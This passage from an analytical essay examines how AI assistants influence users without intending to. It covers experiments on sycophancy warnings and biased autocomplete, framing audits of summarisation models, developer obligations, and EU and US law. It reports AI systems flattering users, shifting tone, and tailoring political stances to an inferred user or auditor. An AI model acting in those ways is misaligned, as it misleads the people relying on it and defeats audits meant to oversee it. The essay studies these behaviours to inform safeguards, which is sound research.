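The warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. They did not significantly change how people judged their own behaviour or whether they meant to put things right. The margins of error allow for a small benefit, a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt, so the experiment doesn't show that the warnings were useless.

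Ibrahim and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Flattery can work even on people who recognise it as insincere. People also tend to accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. And the banners didn't stop participants from feeling that the chatbot understood and cared about them, a feeling that may be how sycophancy has its effect.

Warnings also failed in an experiment on writing. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) studied 2,582 people who wrote about issues such as the death penalty. The researchers gave some of them an autocomplete assistant they had set up to favour one side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, including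 those who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

Warning people before they wrote that the AI would be biased, or telling them afterwards that it had been, did not reduce the shift. The co-author Mor Naaman recalls in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". The suggestions had more influence than the same views presented as fixed text, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues think this is partly because people worked the suggestions into their own writing. A warning may come too late once a person has started to write the suggested opinion as their own.

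### Labels that change something else

A disclaimer could in principle make matters worse by making an assistant seem honest. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice on finance, medicine and AI. Some carried disclaimers, such as a note that the information might be inaccurate or incomplete. One respondent said the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits.

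The idea is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it. The claim about confidence rests on written comments, and the position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people felt it had influenced them. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.26 for those who saw one in a banner at the top, so ratings like these probably don't measure what a disclaimer does.

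A large field experiment gives better evidence that labels can have effects of their own. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues worked with a car-sales website in Asia and randomly varied what 152,634 users saw. Two groups of about 22,000 users each saw summaries of customer reviews that listed a car's strengths and weaknesses, unlabeled for one group and labeled "AI-Generated" for the other. The label raised requests to talk to a dealer from 1,752 to 2,164 but lowered purchases from 70 to 38.

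Choi and colleagues suggest shoppers trust that an AI has read a great many reviews. On this account, the label makes the strengths more convincing, so more people enquire, but it also makes the weaknesses more convincing when people are about to spend roughly $62,000. Both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews, which fits this explanation. There were few purchases, so the size of the drop in purchases is uncertain. The label didn't reduce purchases when the summary listed only strengths.

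People who chat with a chatbot already know what it is, which may explain why an AI label made no difference to political persuasion. Shoppers reading a summary may not know that AI wrote it, so the label gives them new information and becomes part of the choice architecture. Michaelsen makes a similar point about notices in general, calling a nudge with a disclosure attached a "double nudge".

### Was it the intention that mattered?

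The notice that halved persuasion disclosed an intention, while the banner about sycophancy and the warnings about biased suggestions described only a tendency, and neither clearly reduced the influence. Disclosure may therefore protect people mainly when it reveals that someone is trying to change their minds. If so, it will do little against unintended influence, because a truthful notice can't reveal an intention that doesn't exist.

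That is an inference from separate experiments that covered different subjects and measured different things, and none of them tested it. Researchers also planted all the influences, even those the warning described as a mere tendency. A fair test would describe the same influence to some people as a plan and to others as a tendency.

Naming a purpose isn't always enough, either. In the e-book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made little difference. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the labels but didn't connect them to what the chatbot was telling them. The labels didn't show that the chatbot's praise for a sponsored book was part of the promotion.

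Another possibility is that the successful notice worked for some other reason. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested a package of elements and can't separate their effects. Their card disclosed both the chatbot's intention and the position it would push. A developer that has measured the direction of an unintended influence can still disclose that direction.

There is some evidence that the direction of a disclosed bias matters. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,144 people in which a chatbot tried to talk participants out of a misconception. Of those who saw no message about bias, 34.4% completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who had read a strong message that the model was biased against their own political party. Messages about bias against their party also reduced persuasion more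 than a message about bias that gave no direction.

Even this may depend on a suspected intention, because "biased against your party" suggests an opponent, and a patient choosing between two treatments doesn't belong to a side. The experiment also shows that making people suspicious can do harm. The chatbot was correcting false beliefs, so people who became more resistant to it were more likely to keep those beliefs. For the same reason, it would be a bad idea to protect patients with a notice that the assistant is trying to sell them an operation when it isn't. The notice would be untrue, and it might lead them to dismiss accurate information about the operation.

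Intention may matter less for framing than for argument. People who learn that a chatbot is meant to persuade them can look for flaws in its case. But "90 of 100 patients survive" is true, so they would find no flaw in it. A suspicious patient might check the figure, find it correct and feel reassured. Restating it as "10 of 100 patients die" helps, but a general warning doesn't prompt anyone to do that.

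If users get used to seeing notices about intention on chatbots designed to persuade, they may assume that an answer without one is neutral. If a developer then truthfully announced that it had given its assistant no instructions about surgery, patients might trust the survival wording more.

### Disclosing a measured tendency

A developer that can't disclose a purpose could still disclose the effect it has measured. For the heart patient, the notice might read: "This assistant usually reports how many people survive an operation. In tests, 65% of people chose the operation after reading such an answer, compared with 60% of people who also read how many die." The notice would be true whether the habit came from raters or from medical texts, and it would give the direction and size of the effect.

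The developer would have to run the test before writing such a notice. Counting how often the assistant uses the survival wording would show a habit, but only an experiment with people can show how that habit affects their decisions.

The figure might also be wrong for the person reading it, because an assistant's answers can vary with the user. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that models shift their political stance towards the one that the user's wording or stated ideology suggests. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), a model that looks progressive under a standard test question gives recognisably conservative answers when it infers that the user is conservative. If medical answers vary in the same way, an average lean of 5 points towards surgery could conceal a larger lean for patients who sound keen on it and a lean in the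 opposite direction for patients who sound afraid. A developer could publish separate figures for different kinds of question, but the notice would soon become too long to read.

Even an accurate figure is of limited use to one person, who can't subtract 5 percentage points from their own decision. For a framing as simple as this one, giving the number of deaths is better than saying that it is missing. The figure is more useful where the assistant can't easily supply the alternative, for example when it tends to leave out certain treatments. It would also help the experts whom Ivanković and Engelen rely on, who can compare figures across assistants and over time.

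It is unclear whether notices of this kind would protect users. The two closest tests are the experiments on sycophancy banners and on bias against a political party. Their results suggest different answers, and neither experiment dealt with how a risk is worded.

Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by showing one group of people the survival wording, a second group the same wording with the notice, and a third group both wordings. If 65% of the first group and 60% of the third chose the operation, about 1,500 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. To detect a notice that removed only half of the slant, they would need about 5,800 in each. They should count the notice as a success only if it brought the second group's share close to 60%. If that share fell to 50%, the notice would have created a slant against surgery that was larger than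 the original slant towards it.

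## What do developers owe users for influence they did not intend?

Testing how an assistant's wording affects patients would take a developer time and money. It seems fair to demand this of a company that set out to influence people. The obligation is less obvious when nobody at the company planned or noticed the framing, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can be responsible for everything a learning machine does.

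### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is the best-known statement of this doubt. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. With an ordinary product, the instructions determine who has control. Someone who uses a candle normally and burns down their house is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. But the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user could have expected that.

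A machine that learns upsets the usual way of assigning responsibility. In one of Matthias's examples, an office building has elevators that adapt to traffic by trial and error, and one of them leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator had been changing its own settings since installation. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes, so this one isn't a sign of bad workmanship. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which is unrealistic, or face harms that we can't assign to anyone under our usual ideas of responsibility.

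Some writers on automated nudging reply that people remain responsible for automated nudges. They point out that nudges have always worked at a distance, since someone who puts up a poster in a cafeteria needn't meet anyone who reads it. If a restaurant's app switches from one menu to another at five o'clock, the restaurant is as responsible for the second menu as if a waiter had swapped them by hand. A learning system makes the restaurant's part harder to see, but people still program the system, choose its goal and data, and decide what it may change and where to use it.

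This shows that people are involved at every stage. Matthias could accept that, but claims that involvement isn't enough without foresight and control. The reply also fits the restaurant better than an assistant, because the assistant's developer usually has no goal about the patient's treatment.

But an assistant also differs from the elevator, which went on learning after it left the factory. An assistant's underlying model normally stays the same between updates, so the developer can examine the same model that patients will use. Its answers vary from one conversation to the next, but a habit such as preferring the survival wording will show up if someone asks enough questions. Even a developer that did not foresee the habit when training began could have found it before release. Even Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without properly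 warning buyers.

Graff's point that a company may be able to foresee what none of its employees could applies here too. Suppose one employee knows that raters like reassuring answers, another knows that many users ask about surgery, and a third has read the research on framing. If the company never assigned anyone to combine this knowledge, it organised its work badly, even though no employee did anything wrong.

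Other philosophers have since split the responsibility gap into several. There may be nobody to blame for a framing, nobody who can explain it to the patient, nobody who answers for it to the public, and nobody whose job is to prevent the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that when something goes wrong, people expect an account of what happened, which complex systems make harder to give. A company can appoint someone to look for framings and explain the ones they find, even if it is never clear who is to blame.

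### What the developer knows and what the deployer knows

Suppose a hospital builds a model into an app for its patients. Unlike the model's developer, the hospital can't retrain it or compare it with earlier versions, and it probably can't afford an experiment with thousands of people. But the hospital knows things the developer doesn't, such as which leaflets the app summarises and that many patients read the answers the night before they sign a consent form. It can also write the instructions the model receives in every conversation.

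Matthias's point about instructions suggests how developers and deployers could divide the work. If the developer tells deployers that its model gives only the survival rate in 80% of answers about operations, the hospital can instruct the app to give the death rate as well. A hospital that ignores the warning takes on much of the responsibility. If the developer says nothing, the hospital is more like the owner of the exploding candle, although it should still try the app on a few typical questions before giving it to patients.

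OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, encourages companies that build on those models to follow its principles on transparency but doesn't require them to. One reason to leave them this freedom is that they may understand their customers better than OpenAI does. But patients who use a hospital's app built on one of these models can't see which principles the hospital has adopted, and the hospital can't choose sensibly unless it knows how the model behaves by default.

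### How much care is reasonable?

The law of negligence deals with harm that nobody meant to cause. Roughly, people are negligent if they expose others to a foreseeable risk when they could have taken a precaution at a reasonable cost. In a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

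B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the loss.

We can apply this to the million patients, 50,000 of whom choose the operation only because of the survival wording. Suppose a good test would cost the developer $400,000 and changing the wording would cost $100,000. Before the test, the developer thinks there is a 2% chance that the wording has an effect this large and a 98% chance that it has none. It would change the wording only if the test found an effect, so the expected cost is $402,000, and the expected number of swayed decisions prevented is 2% of 50,000, or 1,000. The precaution is therefore worth taking if being swayed does a patient, on average, harm equivalent to more than $402.

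Suppose the developer has run the test and found the effect. The only remaining expense is the $100,000 change, which would prevent all 50,000 swayed decisions. The change is worth making if being swayed costs a patient more than $2. The duty is now much stricter because the developer has little doubt about the risk and has already paid for the test, which was the expensive step.

Like James in the cafeteria, the developer is making a decision if it now keeps the wording. This can be the right choice, for instance if patients understand the survival figure better than any alternative. But the developer has to give a reason like that, and can't just say that the wording was already there.

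Negligence law discourages companies from choosing not to test for unintended influence, because liability can depend on what they should have known as well as what they did know. For a decision about heart surgery, $402 is not a high threshold, so the developer in this example should probably have run the test. A recipe wording that changed what people had for dinner might not justify the same expense. Testing many wordings in one study also lowers the cost per wording.

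The loss is harder to estimate than the cost. Some swayed patients will do better with the operation than they would have with the drugs, and others will do worse. The gains and losses might add up to zero, but the developer would still owe something to those who did worse, just as a careless driver can't set one pedestrian's injuries against another's good luck. If half of the 50,000 are worse off and we count only them, the threshold after the test is $4 for each patient harmed. We might also count a loss to everyone whose decision depended on a choice of words, even if they recovered well.

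Negligence is more useful here as a moral standard than as a way for patients to win compensation. A patient who sues usually has to show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. In this example, the wording swayed 50,000 people, but someone who chose the operation has only about a 1 in 13 chance of being one of them, so no ordinary patient could prove that the wording swayed them. A regulator that can look at all the answers together is better able to detect this influence than any one patient.

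### From a principle to a requirement

Klenk recommends that designers make avoiding manipulation an explicit goal and work towards it in three stages, which they repeat as the requirements become more specific. In the conceptual stage, they define manipulation, and their definition affects what they build. A team that defines it as hidden influence will look for things to disclose and may be satisfied with a disclaimer, while one that defines it as indifference to people's reasons will look at how training came to favour a certain wording.

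In the empirical stage, the designers ask users and others with a stake in the system what they consider manipulative. The answers matter but can't settle the question alone. Klenk imagines an AI system that has led its users to see covert influence as legitimate. It would be a mistake to revise the definition of manipulation to fit their new views.

In the design stage, developers turn the results into requirements that engineers can check. For the heart patient, one requirement might be that any answer that includes an operation's survival rate also includes its death rate.

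Klenk doubts that asking raters to mark down manipulative answers during preference training would work, because people have a poor record of spotting manipulation and their judgments often differ from philosophers' definitions of it.

Klenk adds that some problems emerge only after release, so developers should keep monitoring their systems. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a precedent. In June 2025, the company updated its o4-mini model to improve the length of answers, then withdrew the update less than a week later because automated monitoring had detected an unintended increase in content flags. A developer could respond as quickly to unintended framing if it had a way to measure and monitor it.

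Klenk's paper is a research agenda and leaves the detailed requirements to later work. It is also about manipulation, and by-product influence may not count as manipulation. But a team could follow the same stages with a broader goal, such as avoiding any framing that changes people's decisions without giving them a reason to change them.

### An audit of 1,000 summaries

Suppose a developer has its assistant summarise 1,000 documents about medical treatments, then labels the tone of each document and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. It finds that 180 summaries are more positive than their sources, 40 are more negative, and 780 match. The framing-change fraction, the measure used by Alessa and colleagues, adds the changes together:

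(180 + 40) / 1,000 = 22%

The net tilt subtracts one from the other:

(180 − 40) / 1,000 = 14 percentage points towards positive

The developer needs both figures. The fraction is the chance that a reader gets a summary with the wrong tone. The tilt shows whether the errors push readers as a group in one direction. With 110 changes each way, the tilt would be zero, but 22% of patients would still read a summary with the wrong tone, and it wouldn't help them that other patients' summaries were wrong in the opposite direction. With 140 positive changes and no negative ones, fewer patients would get a bad summary, but the tilt would still be 14 points.

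Real models differ on this. Alessa and colleagues don't report a net tilt, but it follows from their breakdown of the changes in product reviews:

| Model | More positive than source | More negative than source | Framing-change fraction | Net tilt, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 16.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 14.9% | +0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 14.5% | −1.5 |
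| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 34.5% | −13.1 |

Three of the models changed the tone of about one review in seven, with almost no overall shift toward positive or negative. Phi-3-mini made reviews noticeably less positive. A developer that measured only the overall shift would have missed most of the errors in the other three models.

Labelling errors affect the tilt less than the fraction, provided the labeller makes the same kinds of mistake on sources and summaries. Such mistakes create false changes in both directions about equally often, and these inflate the fraction but mostly cancel out in the tilt. With 1,000 summaries, chance alone could move either figure in the invented audit by about 3 points, so a tilt of 14 points is well beyond chance.

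An average can still hide the slant that matters to the heart patient. Suppose half of the 1,000 documents were about operations and half about drugs. Among the 500 on operations, 160 summaries were more positive and 10 more negative, a tilt of 30 points. Among the 500 on drugs, 20 were more positive and 30 more negative, a tilt of −2. The totals are still 180 and 40. If the assistant had made both treatments sound better by the same amount, a patient comparing them might have chosen as before, but here it has favoured operations.

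An audit like this isn't expensive. The whole study by Alessa and colleagues took about 360 hours on graphics processors, which would probably cost a few hundred dollars to rent, plus fees for the commercial models and the researchers' time. But the audit measures only tone, so a developer who found a large tilt on a serious subject would still need an experiment with people to test whether it affects their decisions.

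### Eighteen attempts at a fix

Removing a slant can be harder than finding it. Alessa and colleagues tested 18 fixes on the three open models in the table, 15 for summaries and three for false statements about the news. Some of the summary fixes told the model to stay neutral or to check its own draft for bias. Others made it summarise the beginning, middle and end separately, changed the order of the text, or adjusted the probability of certain words as the model wrote.

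The effect on the framing-change fraction for product reviews depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Without a fix | Best of the 15 fixes | Worst of the 15 fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 13.6% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 18.9% | 26.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 22.5% | 33.2% |

Every fix helped Phi-3-mini, which had the most room for improvement, and made Llama-3.2-3B worse. Across all 90 combinations of fix, model and type of text, including the news interviews, the framing-change fraction fell in 27. The primacy score, which measures leaning towards the start of the source, fell in only one.

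The simplest fix was an instruction to be unbiased, cover the whole text and keep its tone. It lowered the fraction for Llama-3-8B's interview summaries from 21.9% to 21.0%, but raised the fraction for Llama-3.2-3B's review summaries from 14.9% to 24.0%. A deployer that added such an instruction without checking the results could easily make its product worse.

The best fix for Llama-3-8B's review summaries lowered the fraction by 0.9 points, or nine summaries in 1,000, which could be chance. More troublingly, it raised the primacy score from 7.0% to 18.4%, and it worked partly by multiplying the probability of negative words by 0.3. In an answer about surgery, "die" might well be one of them. A fix like this could lower the fraction while tilting the remaining errors towards the positive, because someone had decided that the model should use fewer negative words.

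The rise in the primacy score may be partly an artefact of longer or more detailed summaries. Nearly all the fixes raised the score, including those meant to lower it, and most also made summaries resemble every part of the source more closely. All three models are also small and old, so the results may not carry over to current assistants.

Still, it would be unreasonable to demand summaries that never change the tone of their source. A developer can be obliged to look for slants, fix those it can, and repeat the audit after each fix. The heart patient's case is easier than the general one because adding the number of deaths to a survival rate is a narrow change that anyone can check and a developer can train for directly.

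### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's Model Spec aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the February 2025 version tells the assistant not to steer users by selective emphasis or omission, and bars deployers from feigning neutrality while pushing an agenda. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise the assistant's objectivity, and says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

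Most of these promises are about intention. They would count against an instruction like the clinic company's, at least if the assistant presented itself as neutral. They hardly apply to a survival wording that raters happened to like, because an assistant with no agenda about surgery can't steer patients in pursuit of one. But some of the Model Spec's rules concern the answer itself. For example, the assistant shouldn't change its stance just to agree with the user, and a sycophantic answer breaks that rule even if nobody intended it.

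Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to try to create false impressions, including through true statements, misleading framing or selective emphasis. It also says Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should treat discomfort about disclosing how it is influencing someone as a warning sign. These rules, too, are mainly about what Claude tries to do, and Claude can't apply the disclosure rule to a habit that neither it nor Anthropic has noticed.

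But under the constitution, Claude should also protect people's ability to reason for themselves, partly by offering balanced perspectives where relevant. An answer that gives only the survival rate could unintentionally fall short of that. Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The constitution gives this as one of its reasons, and it applies to unintended influence too.

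The constitution lets Claude frame things compassionately, as long as it doesn't mislead. It suggests that someone with a difficult diagnosis may not want to hear how likely a treatment is to work, and that Claude may need to gently find out what they want to know. That seems right for patients who would rather not see the number of deaths. But a model trained to be compassionate could also leave the number out for patients who would have wanted it.

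Both documents set a target that models can miss. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, which they call a "north star". Tests like these could catch some unintended influence, such as sycophancy. But a test that grades answers one at a time could pass every answer with the survival wording, since each is accurate. To detect a model's tendency to use that wording, a test would have to count wordings across many answers, as the audit does.

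OpenAI also deliberately adjusts the order and tone of answers, though not to influence which treatment anyone chooses. According to its release notes, a February 2026 update made ChatGPT more reliable at putting the most important information first. A March update removed unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. These changes probably improved most answers. But which fact about an operation is most important depends on what the patient cares about, and the number of deaths may seem like an unnecessary caveat to someone who isn't having the operation. A company that regularly revises such features would also find it hard to argue that they are beyond its control.

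### Does the law require intent?

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, causes them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers selling a system as well as using it, so it can apply to both developers and deployers.

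The word "effect" in the ban suggests that intention doesn't matter, but "purposefully" suggests that it does. One way to reconcile them is to read the ban as requiring that somebody chose the technique on purpose, but not that they wanted it to distort behaviour as much as it did. On this reading, the clinic company couldn't defend itself by saying that it only hoped to raise bookings slightly, but a developer that never chose a technique would be outside the ban.

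The Act's preamble says that a company can break the law without intending to cause significant harm. It adds that it may not be possible to presume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the company couldn't reasonably foresee or control. A model's wording habits are part of the system, so they don't count as outside factors. The preamble therefore gives the developer little help, but the Act still contains the word "purposefully".

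The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices interpret "purposefully" in the AI Act's ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques broadly. They include techniques that objectively aim to undermine people's free choice. They also say that a system can learn to manipulate without any human intending it, either because its training data contains many examples of manipulation or because manipulation earned it good ratings from people. This comes close to trained-in influence. By-product influence would qualify only if the sources were themselves manipulative, much as on Pepp and colleagues' account of manipulation. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

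Even on the broad reading, the survival wording would probably be lawful. It is hard to show that an accurate survival rate appreciably impairs a patient's ability to decide, because the patient can subtract it from 100 to get the death rate. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so courts have a reason to reserve the ban for serious cases. It would more likely apply to a sycophantic assistant that encouraged a frightened patient to refuse a life-saving operation.

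Article 50 applies regardless of intent, but it requires much less. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A developer can comply without changing how the chatbot frames anything, and in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a label of this kind didn't reduce persuasion. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors and explain how any personal data is used for targeting. They add that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, because a company could misreport its purpose. When influence has no sponsor or purpose to disclose, detecting it would depend mostly on the audit.

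Consumer law may apply to unintended influence more easily. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. EU law on unfair commercial practices is similar, and covers presentations likely to deceive the average consumer even when the information is factually correct.

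Quan and Shen argue that the inflated hotel summaries on TripAdvisor may meet the FTC's test. They also argue that the inflation harms competition, because weak hotels gain the most from it. They doubt that disclosure alone would solve this and want the FTC to investigate how platforms summarise reviews. Their evidence that the inflation is material is weaker. They cite surveys in which up to 98% of consumers read reviews before buying and 58% of American adults use AI summaries in online searches. These surveys show that people read such texts, but they don't show that a more positive tone changes which hotel people book.

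The FTC's test could also apply to the heart patient. In its 1983 statement, the FTC presumes that health claims are material. It judges a practice aimed at a particular group by its effect on a reasonable member of that group, and notes that terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. A hospital app for heart patients would have to meet that standard. The difficult part would be showing that "90 of 100 patients survive" is misleading. A regulator would need evidence that patients come away with a false idea of the risk, for example that they underestimate the number of deaths when asked.

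Omissions may be easier to challenge than wording. If the app summarised a guideline and left out the pages on complications, patients could end up with a false belief that they could not correct by arithmetic. The 1983 statement also presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the missing information to evaluate the product. A developer whose own audit had revealed the omission would find that presumption hard to dispute.
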